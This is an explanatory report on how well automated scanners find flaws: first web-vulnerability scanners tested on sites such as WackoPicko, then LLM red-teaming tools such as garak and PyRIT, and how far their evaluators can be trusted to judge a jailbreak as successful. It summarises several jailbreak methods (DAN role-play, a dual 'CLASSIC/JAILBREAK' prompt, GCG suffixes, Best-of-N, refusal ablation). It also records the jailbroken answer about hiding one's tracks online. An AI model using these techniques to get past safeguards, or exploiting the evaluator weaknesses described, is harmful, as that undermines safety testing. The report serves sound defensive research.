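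HP's claim would be weak evidence on its own, but the maker of Netsparker, a scanner Suto had not tested, supplied the details that HP left out. It ran Netsparker on the same sites as soon as the study appeared and published the scan files. Invicti's *Netsparker Detects More Web Vulnerabilities Than Other Scanners in Larry Suto Report* (2010) lists five flaws that none of Suto's seven products had found.

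The post also describes an entry on Suto's list that was not a flaw. A page on Acunetix's site appeared to run any code a visitor submitted, but it ran only code that exactly matched a test string containing `acunetix_wvs_security_test`. Acunetix had put the page there to demonstrate its own check.

Both corrections to the ground truth are valid. Netsparker's claim to rank just behind NTOSpider among the trained scanners is less reliable, because the vendor ran the test itself after Suto had published the results. In its post, the vendor also says the scan had no false positives, then acknowledges some in the same paragraph.

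The errors come from how Suto built his list of flaws. He merged the findings of all seven products and checked them by hand, so the list left out any flaw that every product missed. His miss rates are therefore probably too low overall, even though he counted a few individual misses unfairly. The choice of sites also affected the ranking. *Comparing web application scanners* (Stuttard, 2010), a reply from Burp's maker, notes that the test applications belonged to other scanner vendors, so Burp was not tested on a site of its own. NTOSpider was, and that site had 42 flaws. WebInspect's poor result on its own site is the finding least weakened by the replies, since HP gave no specific correction.

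### WackoPicko

Doupé and colleagues avoided an incomplete list of flaws by planting the flaws themselves. They rejected teaching sites such as WebGoat because they were not realistic enough, and other well-known test applications, such as SiteGenerator, because vendors might have optimised their scanners for them. Old versions of real software would have contained undocumented flaws, so they could not have calculated a false-negative rate.

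They ran eleven scanners on WackoPicko, eight commercial and three open-source, at prices from nothing to $32,500. Before each scan they restored the site to the same state, with ten ordinary users, nine pictures and five administrators. Each scanner ran in three set-ups:

- INITIAL: the scanner received only the address of the home page.
- CONFIG: it also received a valid username and password, or a recorded login.
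- MANUAL: a researcher browsed the site through the scanner first, visiting each vulnerable page, uploading a picture, buying another and applying a coupon.

No scanner found more than six of the sixteen flaws, even with the results of all three set-ups combined. Together the eleven scanners made 50 of a possible 176 detections, or 28 per cent, and only 33 of the 50 came from the INITIAL set-up. Eight of the flaws were not found by any scanner. A group of students with average security skills found all but one of the sixteen. Doupé and colleagues do not give the size of the group or the hours it worked, so the effort required is unknown.

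The WackoPicko results also indicate how much Suto's method can inflate detection rates. If Doupé and colleagues had listed only the flaws that at least one scanner found, the list would have had eight entries instead of sixteen, and the average detection rate would have been 57 per cent instead of 28.

Six products took part in both Suto's 2010 test and the WackoPicko test, and their order was almost exactly reversed.

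| Product | Flaws found in Suto's trained scans | Flaws found on WackoPicko (of 16) | False positives per WackoPicko scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTOSpider | 94% | 3 | 1–3 |
| Hailstorm | 62% | 4 | 3–11 |
| AppScan | 55% | 5 | 11–26 |
| Acunetix | 47% | 6 | 1–7 |
| Burp | 36% | 6 | 1–6 |
| WebInspect | 33% | 6 | 215–317 |

Some of this is probably chance, because the WackoPicko counts differ by only a flaw or two and the researchers used older versions of most products. Still, NTOSpider found nearly every flaw on one site and only three of sixteen on another, so a scanner's detection rate on one site is a poor guide to its rate on others. Price didn't predict detection either. Burp, at about $190, found as many flaws as WebInspect, which cost at least $6,000.

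### Why eight flaws escaped every scanner

Several of the eight vulnerabilities were behind a login. WackoPicko asks new users for their first name and later puts it, without sanitizing it, into a database query on a page that lists people with similar names. To find this stored SQL injection, a scanner has to register, log in and open that page. Five scanners created accounts, including WebInspect, which created 127, but in the INITIAL set-up only Hailstorm then visited vulnerable pages that required a login. No scanner reported the flaw, and Doupé and colleagues suspect that none was looking for stored SQL injection.

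The administrators' area had two flaws of its own. Its session cookie was a number that went up by one at each login, so an attacker could guess a valid cookie. No scanner reported this. The site issued the cookie only after a successful login, and the researchers had withheld the administrators' passwords, as an owner testing a live site probably would. The other flaw was an account with the username "admin" and the password "admin". NTOSpider tried that combination and got in, but it did not report the weak login, although the page that came back differed from the response to every other login attempt.

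More of the scanners failed on uploads. WackoPicko saves each picture in a folder named after the tag the user types, so a tag beginning with `../../` lets an attacker overwrite files elsewhere on the server. No scanner uploaded a picture in the INITIAL or CONFIG set-ups. After a demonstration, AppScan uploaded 324 pictures and WebInspect 166, but neither detected the flaw. Three others could not use a demonstration because their built-in browsers or proxies failed to pass on the file.

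Users have to preview and confirm picture comments before posting them. The preview page neutralises any script in the comment, but the final page does not. Most scanners stopped testing after the safe preview, a shortcut that saves time but made them miss the vulnerability. WebInspect continued and posted a comment that worked as an attack, but failed to report it.

The remaining three flaws depend on what the application is for:

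- Changing the user number in the address of a sample profile opens other people's profiles without a login. Only three scanners tried a different number, and only NTOSpider tried one that worked. It could not tell that the page it received was supposed to be private.
- Anyone who has the address of a high-quality picture can download it without paying. This is the flaw that the students missed as well.
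- Customers can reuse the discount coupon, as mentioned earlier.

In each case the server returns an ordinary page with no error message or injected script. A scanner would have to know the site's rules to detect anything wrong.

These cases qualify Grossman's view that crawling is nearly always the reason scanners miss vulnerabilities. Crawling caused many of the misses, but NTOSpider logged in as the administrator and WebInspect planted a working script, and neither scanner's analysis module detected that the attack had worked. Five scanners found the guestbook's stored XSS flaw without help, and the other six missed it for simpler reasons. Burp and N-Stalker did not recognise the comment box as an input field. w3af left the name field blank while it attacked the comment field, so the site rejected every entry. Hailstorm was running in a fast mode and sent only harmless default text.

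### False alarms from echoed text and error pages

False positives on WackoPicko ranged from 0 in every Milescan scan to 317 in one WebInspect scan. That WebInspect scan found five of the planted flaws. If it reported each of them once, fewer than 2 per cent of its findings were real.

Most of the false positives across all the scanners were reports of "server path disclosure", in which an application reveals where its files are stored. Many of them arose because the scanner found text it had submitted itself. For example, a scanner might test whether it can make the guestbook open a file on the server by submitting `/etc/passwd`, the location of a standard file on Unix-like systems, as a comment. The guestbook displays the comment. When the scanner later searches the same page for anything that looks like a file path, it finds `/etc/passwd` and reports that the server has disclosed it, although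 the server never opened the file.

The error is easy to make because echoed text is sometimes the right evidence. A site has a reflected XSS flaw if it returns the scanner's script unchanged, but returning a file name that the scanner submitted doesn't prove a leak. The contents of the file would be good evidence, since the scanner could not have supplied them. A scanner could also record everything it submits and ignore those strings when it checks for leaks. garak's "DAN" detectors had the same weakness.

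WebInspect also mistook addresses in WackoPicko's links, such as `/users/home.php`, for locations on the server's disk, and wrongly reported path disclosure. Suto had ranked WebInspect among the best products at avoiding false positives, but he counted only serious types of flaw, which did not include path disclosure.

Misleading error pages also cause false alarms, as Suto had already noticed in 2007. Web servers send a numerical code with each page, such as 200 for a successful request or 404 for a missing page. Many scanners guess the names of files that an owner may have left on the server by accident, such as `backup.zip`, and use the code to check whether each file exists. But some sites send an error page with the code 200 when a page is missing, so a scanner that relies on the code will report that every file it guessed exists.

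CGISecurity describes the usual remedy. The scanner first requests an address that certainly does not exist and keeps the page it gets back. If the response to a later guess is similar enough to that page, the scanner treats the guessed file as missing. How similar the pages must be is a matter of judgement, particularly when the error page repeats the requested address or changes between visits. The post also suggests a simple test for buyers, who can run the scanner against a web server that returns 200 for every request and count the vulnerabilities it reports.

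Timing tests can also raise false alarms, but they can find flaws that other tests miss. WackoPicko has a password checker that passes the visitor's text to the operating system, but the results of an injected command never appear on the page. Burp was the only scanner to find this flaw. It injected a command that made the server contact itself 100 times, and detected that the page took much longer to load. The SANS Internet Storm Center warns that a busy scan can also slow the server down and cause a false alarm, and recommends repeating the test by hand after the scan has finished.

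### Stored flaws and the Stanford test

Bau, Bursztein and colleagues at Stanford University tested eight leading commercial scanners in *State of the art automated black-box web application vulnerability testing* (2010). They ran the scanners on old versions of Drupal, phpBB and WordPress with well-documented flaws, and on an application of their own with about 90 confirmed vulnerabilities. They did not publish scores for individual products, because they wanted to identify areas for research, not to advise buyers.

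The tools did reasonably well on textbook XSS and SQL injection, where the effect of an attack appears in the next response. Stored versions of these flaws were much harder to detect. In one test, the application saved a username to its database and later inserted it into a query. Some of the stored scripts appeared only on pages that a different user would see. To detect these flaws, a scanner must record what it submitted, revisit the rest of the site, perhaps under another account, and connect a symptom on one page with an input on another. Bau and colleagues mention in their slides that one vendor's chief technology officer acknowledged the weakness.

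Vendors chose to leave some of the other gaps. Bau and colleagues learned that one vendor had chosen not to check for cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a command to another site. None of the tools reported a keystroke logger that the researchers had placed on the login page. According to the slides, vendors may have ignored malware because the payment-card standard did not require them to look for it. When a vendor chooses not to check for a flaw, a miss is weak evidence of how hard the flaw is to detect.

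The Stanford application also contained traps to provoke false positives. None of the scanners wrongly flagged pages that displayed alert boxes as part of their normal behaviour. Two flagged harmless text inside a comment in a script, and one of these reported it 13 times. False positives were otherwise rare, which Bau and colleagues thought might be due to the high density of flaws in their application. This is another example of the base-rate effect, since a site that consists largely of vulnerabilities gives a scanner few opportunities to report a false positive. The maker of Netsparker had made a similar complaint about the demonstration sites in Suto's study, where false positives were rarer than in ordinary use.

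Researchers disagree about whether scanners that raise few false alarms also find more flaws. In Suto's test, the products that missed the most flaws tended to raise the most false alarms. Bau and colleagues found no such pattern. One of their scanners had low rates of both detection and false positives, so a scanner may raise few false alarms because it rarely reports anything.

### The 2018 repeat

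Eight years after the original experiment, Khalil again used WackoPicko to test six scanners for a University of Ottawa master's thesis, *Why Johnny Still Can't Pentest* (2018). Five were open-source (Arachni, Skipfish, Vega, Wapiti and ZAP), and the sixth was the professional version of Burp. Khalil ran each scanner with its default settings and then with settings that extended the crawl and strengthened the attacks.

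All six scanners missed the same eight flaws that every scanner had missed in 2010, and for almost the same reasons. None guessed that the username and password were both "admin". Five created more than 100 accounts each but never logged in with them, so Khalil concluded that they filled in the registration form without recognizing its purpose. After a demonstration, Burp and ZAP could upload pictures and confirm comments, but they still did not detect the flaws in those features.

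Results on the other eight flaws improved. Burp, the only product in both experiments, had found six of them in 2010 and now found all eight, once Khalil had configured it and walked it through the site. ZAP, which is free, found seven. No scan produced more than eight false positives, but Khalil counted only false reports of serious flaws. Under that rule, most of WebInspect's 317 false positives would not have counted.

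A second test in the thesis used WAVSEP, a set of 1,220 vulnerable test cases that a crawler can easily reach, which helps to separate detection from crawling. ZAP found just under 80 per cent of them, compared with 44 per cent of the flaws on WackoPicko. Together, the six scanners found every flaw in WAVSEP, so a team could gain a good deal by using several tools on simple, reachable pages, although adding other scanners to Burp would have found no more flaws on WackoPicko.

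Configuration also mattered more than in Suto's study. Skipfish found 4 per cent of the WAVSEP flaws with default settings and 63 per cent after Khalil adjusted it. Scanners often detected a flaw but reported the wrong type, such as XSS instead of SQL injection. Khalil scored these as misses, and thought this was one of the main reasons an earlier evaluation had given much higher scores.

Khalil offers a theoretical reason for the misses. No program can decide every question about the behaviour of every other program, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, so no scanner can find every vulnerability in every application. But this limit does not explain why a scanner would fail to try the password "admin". The students' success on WackoPicko suggests that ordinary methods could easily find most of the eight flaws.

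In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, Lis notes that research suggests scanners have improved, but that many of the tests used well-known practice applications. Vendors can study such applications in advance, so high scores on them may exaggerate the progress. WackoPicko had been public for eight years when Khalil used it, so the unchanged list of missed flaws is stronger evidence about scanners' abilities than the gains are. Khalil tested the scanner versions available in mid-2018, so their scores should not be used to judge current products.

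## Tests of how LLM scanners decide that an attack worked

In the WackoPicko tests, some web scanners carried out a working attack without detecting it, and others mistook their own submitted text for a leak. LLM scanners also make both kinds of mistake. Researchers have measured evaluator error either by comparing a scanner's labels with human labels or by running different evaluators on the same responses.

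### Hand-labelled responses from four scanners

Brokman and colleagues made the first hands-on comparison of LLM scanners in the second half of 2024. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against Llama 3 8B, Command-R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 attack prompts, and labelled 1,045 responses by hand. All four tools have changed so much since that the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have found the same types of error.

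For each tool, attack type and model, the researchers published the attack success rate (ASR) with a margin of error for the evaluator. garak's largest margin was 26 percentage points, which they equate with a 37 per cent error rate in detecting successful attacks. The ASR in that case was 23 per cent, less than the margin. CyberSecEval's code tests had margins of 18 to 20 points around rates of 10 to 19.5 per cent. The evaluator's errors could fully explain why GPT-4o appeared almost twice as vulnerable as Command-R on these tests.

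The LLM judges in PyRIT and Giskard were the most reliable on average, but not consistently. PyRIT's margin for single-prompt jailbreaks ranged from almost nothing to nearly 16 points, depending on the target model. Some of these figures rest on very little data. The researchers labelled only 45 of PyRIT's multi-turn conversations, about 11 per model.

One of the misread responses came from a "DAN" attack in Giskard. The model answered in character that it was happy to fulfil the request and "able and willing to make unethical content". Giskard's evaluator treated any response containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it recorded that the model had resisted the attack.

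In the other example, an LLM judged a PyRIT attack that told the target to answer every question twice, once under the label "CLASSIC" and once under the label "JAILBREAK", and then asked how to hide one's tracks when visiting restricted websites. The target refused under "CLASSIC" but recommended a virtual private network, the Tor browser and payment in cryptocurrency under "JAILBREAK". The judge made much the same mistake as Giskard's word list. It labelled the attack a failure because the response contained a refusal, even though it wrote in its explanation that the second answer provided information.

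Brokman and colleagues excluded responses whose outcome was open to interpretation. Their error rates therefore apply only to clear cases, and an evaluator would probably make more errors on the full output of a real scan.

### Changing the evaluator in garak

Erez and colleagues tested evaluators on a larger scale in March 2026. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and stored about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They labelled every pair twice, once with garak's default evaluators and once with xAI's LLM Grok-4.1, given a general description of a successful attack. Since the responses were the same, any difference in ASR had to come from the evaluator.

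The two sets of labels differed on more than 5 per cent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six categories. Disagreement ranged from 1.3 per cent for "Continuation" to 97 per cent for "Misleading", which tests whether the model goes along with false claims.

Disagreement alone does not show which evaluator is wrong, so the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the same responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier labels. They counted an evaluator as accurate when it matched GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the results.

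| Attack category | garak's default evaluators | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Package hallucination | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| ANSI escape | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Antivirus and spam signatures | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

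Garak's own evaluators did better only in the last four categories in the table. In three of these, an attack succeeds if the model outputs particular characters, such as a passage from a known text, a control code for a terminal, or a string that antivirus programs recognise. A text search is well suited to finding these, and an LLM judge can only add mistakes. The exception is the fourth category, TAP, in which an attacker LLM refines its jailbreak prompts over several rounds. Both kinds of evaluator did badly on "Topic", which tests whether a model will engage with controversial subjects. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both fail, the attack may lack a clear standard of success.

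Replacing 17 of the evaluators with Grok-4.1 and keeping the rest gave the highest accuracy, 89.9 per cent. Replacing all of them gave 89.3 per cent, so the main reason to replace only some is cost. Replacing the few worst evaluators raised accuracy to 81.9 per cent for an extra 15 cents per scan, and further replacements raised it to 88.6 per cent for $1.66. Full replacement cost $5.25, on top of about $15 for the scan itself. Much of the $5.25 was spent on "Latent injection", a category with very long prompts where Grok-4.1 was only two points more accurate than garak.

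A majority vote of three judges, Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 88.1 per cent of the time. This was slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

### What disagreement implies for the success rate

Disagreement between two evaluators limits how far apart their success rates can be, but the actual gap may be much smaller. Let b be the share of responses that only evaluator A labels as successes, and c the share that only evaluator B labels as successes. Then:

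disagreement = b + c

difference in ASR = b − c

Suppose evaluators A and B disagree on 30 of 100 responses. If A flags all 30 and B flags none of them, their attack success rates (ASRs) differ by 30 points. If each flags 15 that the other does not, their ASRs are identical, but the developer would receive a different list of findings depending on which evaluator the scanner uses.

Erez and colleagues say that reported attack success rates can vary by up to ±33 per cent depending on the evaluator. They calculated this range by adding and subtracting the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The two models' rates would differ by that much only if every disagreement ran in the same direction.

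The evaluators seem to have applied opposite criteria on "Misleading", which would explain their 97 per cent disagreement better than ordinary error. Reversing every label from garak's evaluator would have raised its accuracy from 2 to 98 per cent. Two evaluators that each flagged half the responses at random would disagree only about half the time. To reach 97 per cent by chance, one would have to flag nearly everything and the other almost nothing.

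Garak's current documentation offers a partial explanation. The stated goal of the false-assertion probe is to "make the model expand on a false assertion", but one of the probe's detectors records a hit whenever the response fails to contradict the claim. It would therefore count a reply that changes the subject as a successful attack, even though the model has not expanded on the claim. The instructions for GPT-5.2 defined avoiding the question as a failed attack. This difference could account for all of the disagreement only if nearly every reply was evasive, which seems unlikely. A programming error that swapped the two labels would produce the same numbers.

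The detectors in garak can also disagree on this probe. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists results from three detectors for 150 responses by LFM2-24B-A2B, a model from Liquid AI. One detector passed 64.7 per cent of the responses, another passed 51.3 per cent, and the one that looks for contradictions passed 22 per cent.

The choice of detector also changes which model looks safest. According to AVID, garak's current primary detector passed 82 per cent of Mistral Small's responses and 75.3 per cent of those from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The contradiction detector reversed the order, passing 36.7 per cent for Mistral Small and 46 per cent for Kimi K2.

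### How far to trust the reference labels

Erez and colleagues used an LLM to produce the reference labels, and this may favour other LLMs. Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both worked from general descriptions of a successful attack, so they could easily share an interpretation that a person or the probe's designer would reject.

The study's first author checked GPT-5.2's verdicts on only 200 responses and agreed with 93 per cent of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a failed attack as a success. Four of those ten came from the "Encoding" category, which asks models to decode disguised text, and three from "ANSI escape". The sample covered 25 categories, with an average of about eight responses each, so GPT-5.2 may have been wrong about a large share of the "Encoding" attacks. The reported accuracies for that category, 71.7 per cent for garak and 73.7 for Grok-4.1, are therefore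 unreliable.

The overall result, that Grok-4.1 judges responses more accurately than garak's evaluators, is more robust. If GPT-5.2 was wrong about 7 per cent of responses throughout, each evaluator's true accuracy could be up to 7 points above or below the reported figure. In the worst case for this result, garak's evaluators would be right 79 per cent of the time and Grok-4.1 82 per cent. Grok-4.1 would keep some of its 17-point lead, but selective replacement might lose its 0.6-point advantage.

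The 23,000 responses also include many repeats, because the researchers scanned each model three times at temperature 0 and the second and third scans mostly repeated the first. They sent a category to GPT-5.2 only if garak and Grok-4.1 disagreed on it, so a category in which both evaluators made the same mistake would have been counted as stable.

This study and the 2024 comparison both come from Fujitsu and share two authors. Nothing in either suggests that the company influenced the results, but much of the evidence on scanners' evaluators depends on one group's conventions for labelling attacks. Since version 0.13.2, garak's maker has added a refusal detector, which it describes as a classifier trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples, so the 72 per cent figure may no longer apply.

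### Refusal, compliance and harm

An evaluator's accuracy depends on what its users mean by a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion for success from the judge that applies it, since a judge can apply a poor criterion perfectly. They imagine a precise, easily checked rule that is unrelated to safety, which classes any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable.

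Few researchers write their own criterion for a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which 66 reported an attack success rate (ASR). Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the labelling model. The review covers papers up to June 2025 that call their work red teaming, so it may not represent the whole field.

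Definitions of a successful attack vary in strictness. The loosest counts every response that is not a refusal. A stricter one requires the model to have done what the attacker asked, and the strictest requires a response that could plausibly cause harm. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, a model agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions but gave a sauce recipe, so it neither refused nor complied. In another, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. It had loosely complied, but no reader would believe the story. Two safety classifiers flagged the story as violent, while another classifier and one of the LLM judges treated it as a parody.

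The same question affects a result from the 2024 comparison. One of garak's attacks told the model to play "ANTI-DAN", an overcautious character, and the model's reply included "ANTI-DAN here!" and a promise to be careful. The evaluator searched for "ANTI-DAN:" with a colon, so it recorded a failed attack. Brokman and colleagues counted this as an error because the model had adopted the role. If only harmful output counts as a success, the evaluator's result was correct, but only by accident.

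How a study defines a successful attack can change its attack success rate (ASR) more than many attacks do. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had LLM graders sort 900 responses from a Qwen model into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. One grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 52 per cent of the responses as something other than refusals, but only 16.9 per cent as compliant. From these same labels, a study that counted every non-refusal as a success would report an ASR about three times as high as one that counted only compliant answers.

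No single definition of a successful attack suits every scan. For their own labels, Wan and colleagues varied the definition by type of request. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, they counted any answer that offered steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, they required content that could plausibly do harm. The distinction is sensible, but applying it takes knowledge that an annotator may lack. A programmer can tell whether malware would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

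### Eight evaluators on the same responses

Wan and colleagues then applied eight evaluators from the papers they had reviewed to the same set of responses. They used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a common test set, and two open models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One of the attacks, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters to each prompt. The first author labelled all 1,040 responses to the GCG prompts and found that 48 of the attacks had succeeded.

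The table shows the success rate each evaluator reported, and its errors across both models combined. The GPT-4o judges differ in their prompts, some of which state criteria for harm.

| Evaluator | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
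| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, score from 0 to 10, criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

All eight evaluators gave the same label to 928 of the 1,040 responses (89 per cent). Almost all of these were failed attacks, however, and the evaluators disagreed on 39 of the 48 successful ones. High overall agreement can therefore hide disagreement about most successful attacks.

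The GPT-4o judge that gave scores from 1 to 5 missed 16 successes and raised 16 false alarms. These errors cancelled out, so its overall attack success rate was the same as the human annotator's, 4.6 per cent, even though a third of its findings were false. The match also depended on counting every score of 3 or more as a success. Some researchers count only the maximum score, which would have reduced the judge's rate to 1.3 per cent.

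The refusal list, which has 37 phrases including "never", "is not" and "unethical", wrongly flagged only 2.7 per cent of the failed attacks as successes. That is far below the 30 per cent that Noumi and colleagues assume for pattern matchers, probably because these two models nearly always refuse in stock phrases. Even so, 40 per cent of the list's findings were false, because so few attacks had worked. A toxicity classifier did so badly that the researchers left it out of the comparison. It flagged only three responses and missed all 48 successes, because harmful instructions seldom contain offensive language.

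Two of the evaluators supported opposite conclusions about which model was more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier labeled attacks as successful more than twice as often on Llama 2 as on Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation did the reverse. The human labels showed little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier had missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for fake news and fake reviews. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap found by OpenAI Moderation, the less accurate of the two evaluators, was statistically significant.

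Large differences between attacks remained when the evaluator changed. The researchers also tried disabling refusals by altering the models' internal calculations, and this had a far higher success rate than GCG under every evaluator. Its success rate on Llama 3 still ranged from 65.8 to 97.1 per cent, depending on the evaluator.

These results come from one annotator, one set of English prompts and two models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models refuse in more varied language and may partly comply more often, which could make the refusal list less accurate.

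### Refusals that quote the attack

Noumi and colleagues' red-teaming harness (the software that sends the attacks and collects the results) reported many successful jailbreaks against one system. When they read the responses, they found that most were proper refusals. The evaluator had counted these as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase from the prompt. Noumi and colleagues give no counts, so we can't tell from this incident how common the problem is.

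In the eight-evaluator test, OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human annotator had rejected. Of these false alarms, 32 contained a standard refusal phrase. Most were answers to requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier receives only the response, not the request, and a refusal to explain how to build a bomb is still about bombs.

Some web scanners made the same mistake when they reported `/etc/passwd` as a leak from WackoPicko's guestbook. Ignoring submitted text works less well for LLM scanners, though, because a model that complies often repeats the request too, for example as a heading above the instructions. The evaluator has to check whether the rest of the reply fulfils the request.

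Searching for signs of refusal instead leads to the opposite error, as the "unethical" example showed. LLM judges can make this error too. Gao found that putting one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer often changed a small LLM judge's label from success to failure.

### How reliable LLM judges are

Published measurements of LLM judges' accuracy range from nearly 90 per cent to little better than guessing, mostly because the judges were tested on different sets of responses.

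The worst results are in a study by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models with five methods and collected 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time. One was the HarmBench classifier, which had matched human labels on 90 per cent of the responses in Gao's test. Its lowest score in this study was 45 per cent, for one combination of model and attack.

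The two results are compatible. Gao used the data set that the classifier's developers had built to validate it, whereas Schwinn and colleagues sent a response to human labellers only if another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged it as harmful. This saved them from labelling thousands of plain refusals, but it also removed most of the easy cases. Their figures therefore measure how judges perform on responses that StrongREJECT flagged, rightly or wrongly, and can't be used to work out how many successful attacks it missed.

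These are the right cases, however, for anyone who plans to use a second judge to check the findings of a first. In Noumi and colleagues' calculation, the second judge had a likelihood ratio of 8.5 and raised precision from 14 to 57 per cent. A judge that is right 55 per cent of the time on both successes and failures has a ratio of only 1.2 and would raise precision to about 16 per cent. Schwinn and colleagues also found types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong, so adding more judges of the same kind is not a dependable solution.

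The human labellers judged only about 22 per cent of the flagged responses to be harmful. (The paper's percentages appear to be reversed, but its counts and description of the scores support this reading.) False positives were especially common for Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a prompt and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, the attack can be counted as a success because the judge wrongly rates a harmless response as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of all the methods, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

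Other judges err in the opposite direction. Bin Safi's eight graders labelled between 1 and 24.8 per cent of the same 900 responses as compliant. Of another 900 responses, from Google's Gemma 3 12B, the grader Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliant, while the reference grader labelled 128. The two still agreed on 78 per cent of the labels, but a grader that called every response a refusal would have agreed with the reference on almost 72 per cent.

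The failure came from how the small graders applied the instructions, which described an evasive answer as one that retreats into fiction, role-play or general information without giving harmful detail. Many jailbreaks ask for harmful detail in the form of a story, and the small graders responded to the form. For attacks with a fictional setting, the reference grader found 26 compliant answers in the first set of responses. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of them compliant, whereas gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, labelled all 26 compliant. Printing the number of responses in each class would reveal the problem without any human labels, because it would show that a grader never used one of its four labels.

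Leaving out the three weakest graders narrowed the range on the first set to 12.2 to 24.8 per cent, still a factor of two. Human labels for a sample of the same responses gave an estimate of 27.1 per cent, higher than any grader's. Pairs of annotators gave the same label in 85 per cent of cases on one set and 79 per cent on the other, which limits how much accuracy anyone can expect from a judge under these instructions.

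Two other recent checks also found more misses than false alarms. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses, mostly ones on which the automated grader had been inconsistent or had abstained. The grader's precision was 85 per cent and its recall was 69 per cent. Using the human labels instead raised the measured success rates by no more than six points, because the human labels changed only a small share of the full results.

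The evaluators used in the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) matched human labels on 89 per cent of 600 responses, and their false-positive rate stayed below 5 per cent for every model. They missed 33 per cent of the successful jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4 per cent in cybersecurity. A model could therefore appear safer in biology than in cybersecurity simply because the evaluators missed more of its harmful answers there.

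## What LLM scanners leave untested

An LLM scanner can miss a weakness much as a web scanner misses a page its crawler never reaches. If the LLM scanner never sends an attack that would have worked, the evaluator has no response to judge, and the report doesn't show that anything is missing. When the target is a whole application, the scanner may also leave the application's accounts, documents, tools or rules untested.

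Derczynski and colleagues acknowledged several gaps when they introduced garak in 2024. All its probes were in English, many used a fixed list of prompts, which makes an audit brittle, and the tool did not test for faults in the surrounding system, such as weak access controls. Current releases have narrowed most of these gaps. Derczynski and colleagues also argued that nobody can know all the weaknesses of even one model, so they presented garak as an aid to human assessment.

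### Prompts that age

Derczynski and colleagues compare fixed prompts to machine-learning data sets, which become less useful as they age. Scores keep rising, perhaps partly because the prompts have entered training data, while fewer of the prompts resemble current attacks. If a company runs the same suite every year, its results could improve without the company becoming any harder to attack.

A low success rate for fixed attacks can be weak evidence that a defence will stop attackers who adapt to it. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, the rate exceeded 90 per cent for most of the twelve. The study did not measure what any scanner misses.

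Garak now includes adaptive probes, which need one model to write the attacks and often another to judge them. According to garak's documentation, using the same model as attacker, target and judge may cause false negatives.

### Languages and long conversations

In the 2024 comparison by Brokman and colleagues, PyRIT and Giskard could test in languages other than English, while garak and CyberSecEval could not. According to NVIDIA, garak can now translate prompts before it sends them. This helps, particularly because safety training is weakest in languages with little training data (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, 2026). But the translated prompts still test for attacks conceived in English, so they will miss insults, scams and political lies that exist only in the other language.

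PyRIT was also the only one of the four tools with a separate category of multi-turn attacks, which span several messages. Dheekonda and colleagues, who work for a competing vendor, report that PyRIT now offers several such strategies and can test with images, audio and video as well as text. garak has added multi-turn probes, and Giskard's *New LLM vulnerability scanner for dynamic multi-turn red teaming* describes similar tests in the company's own product.

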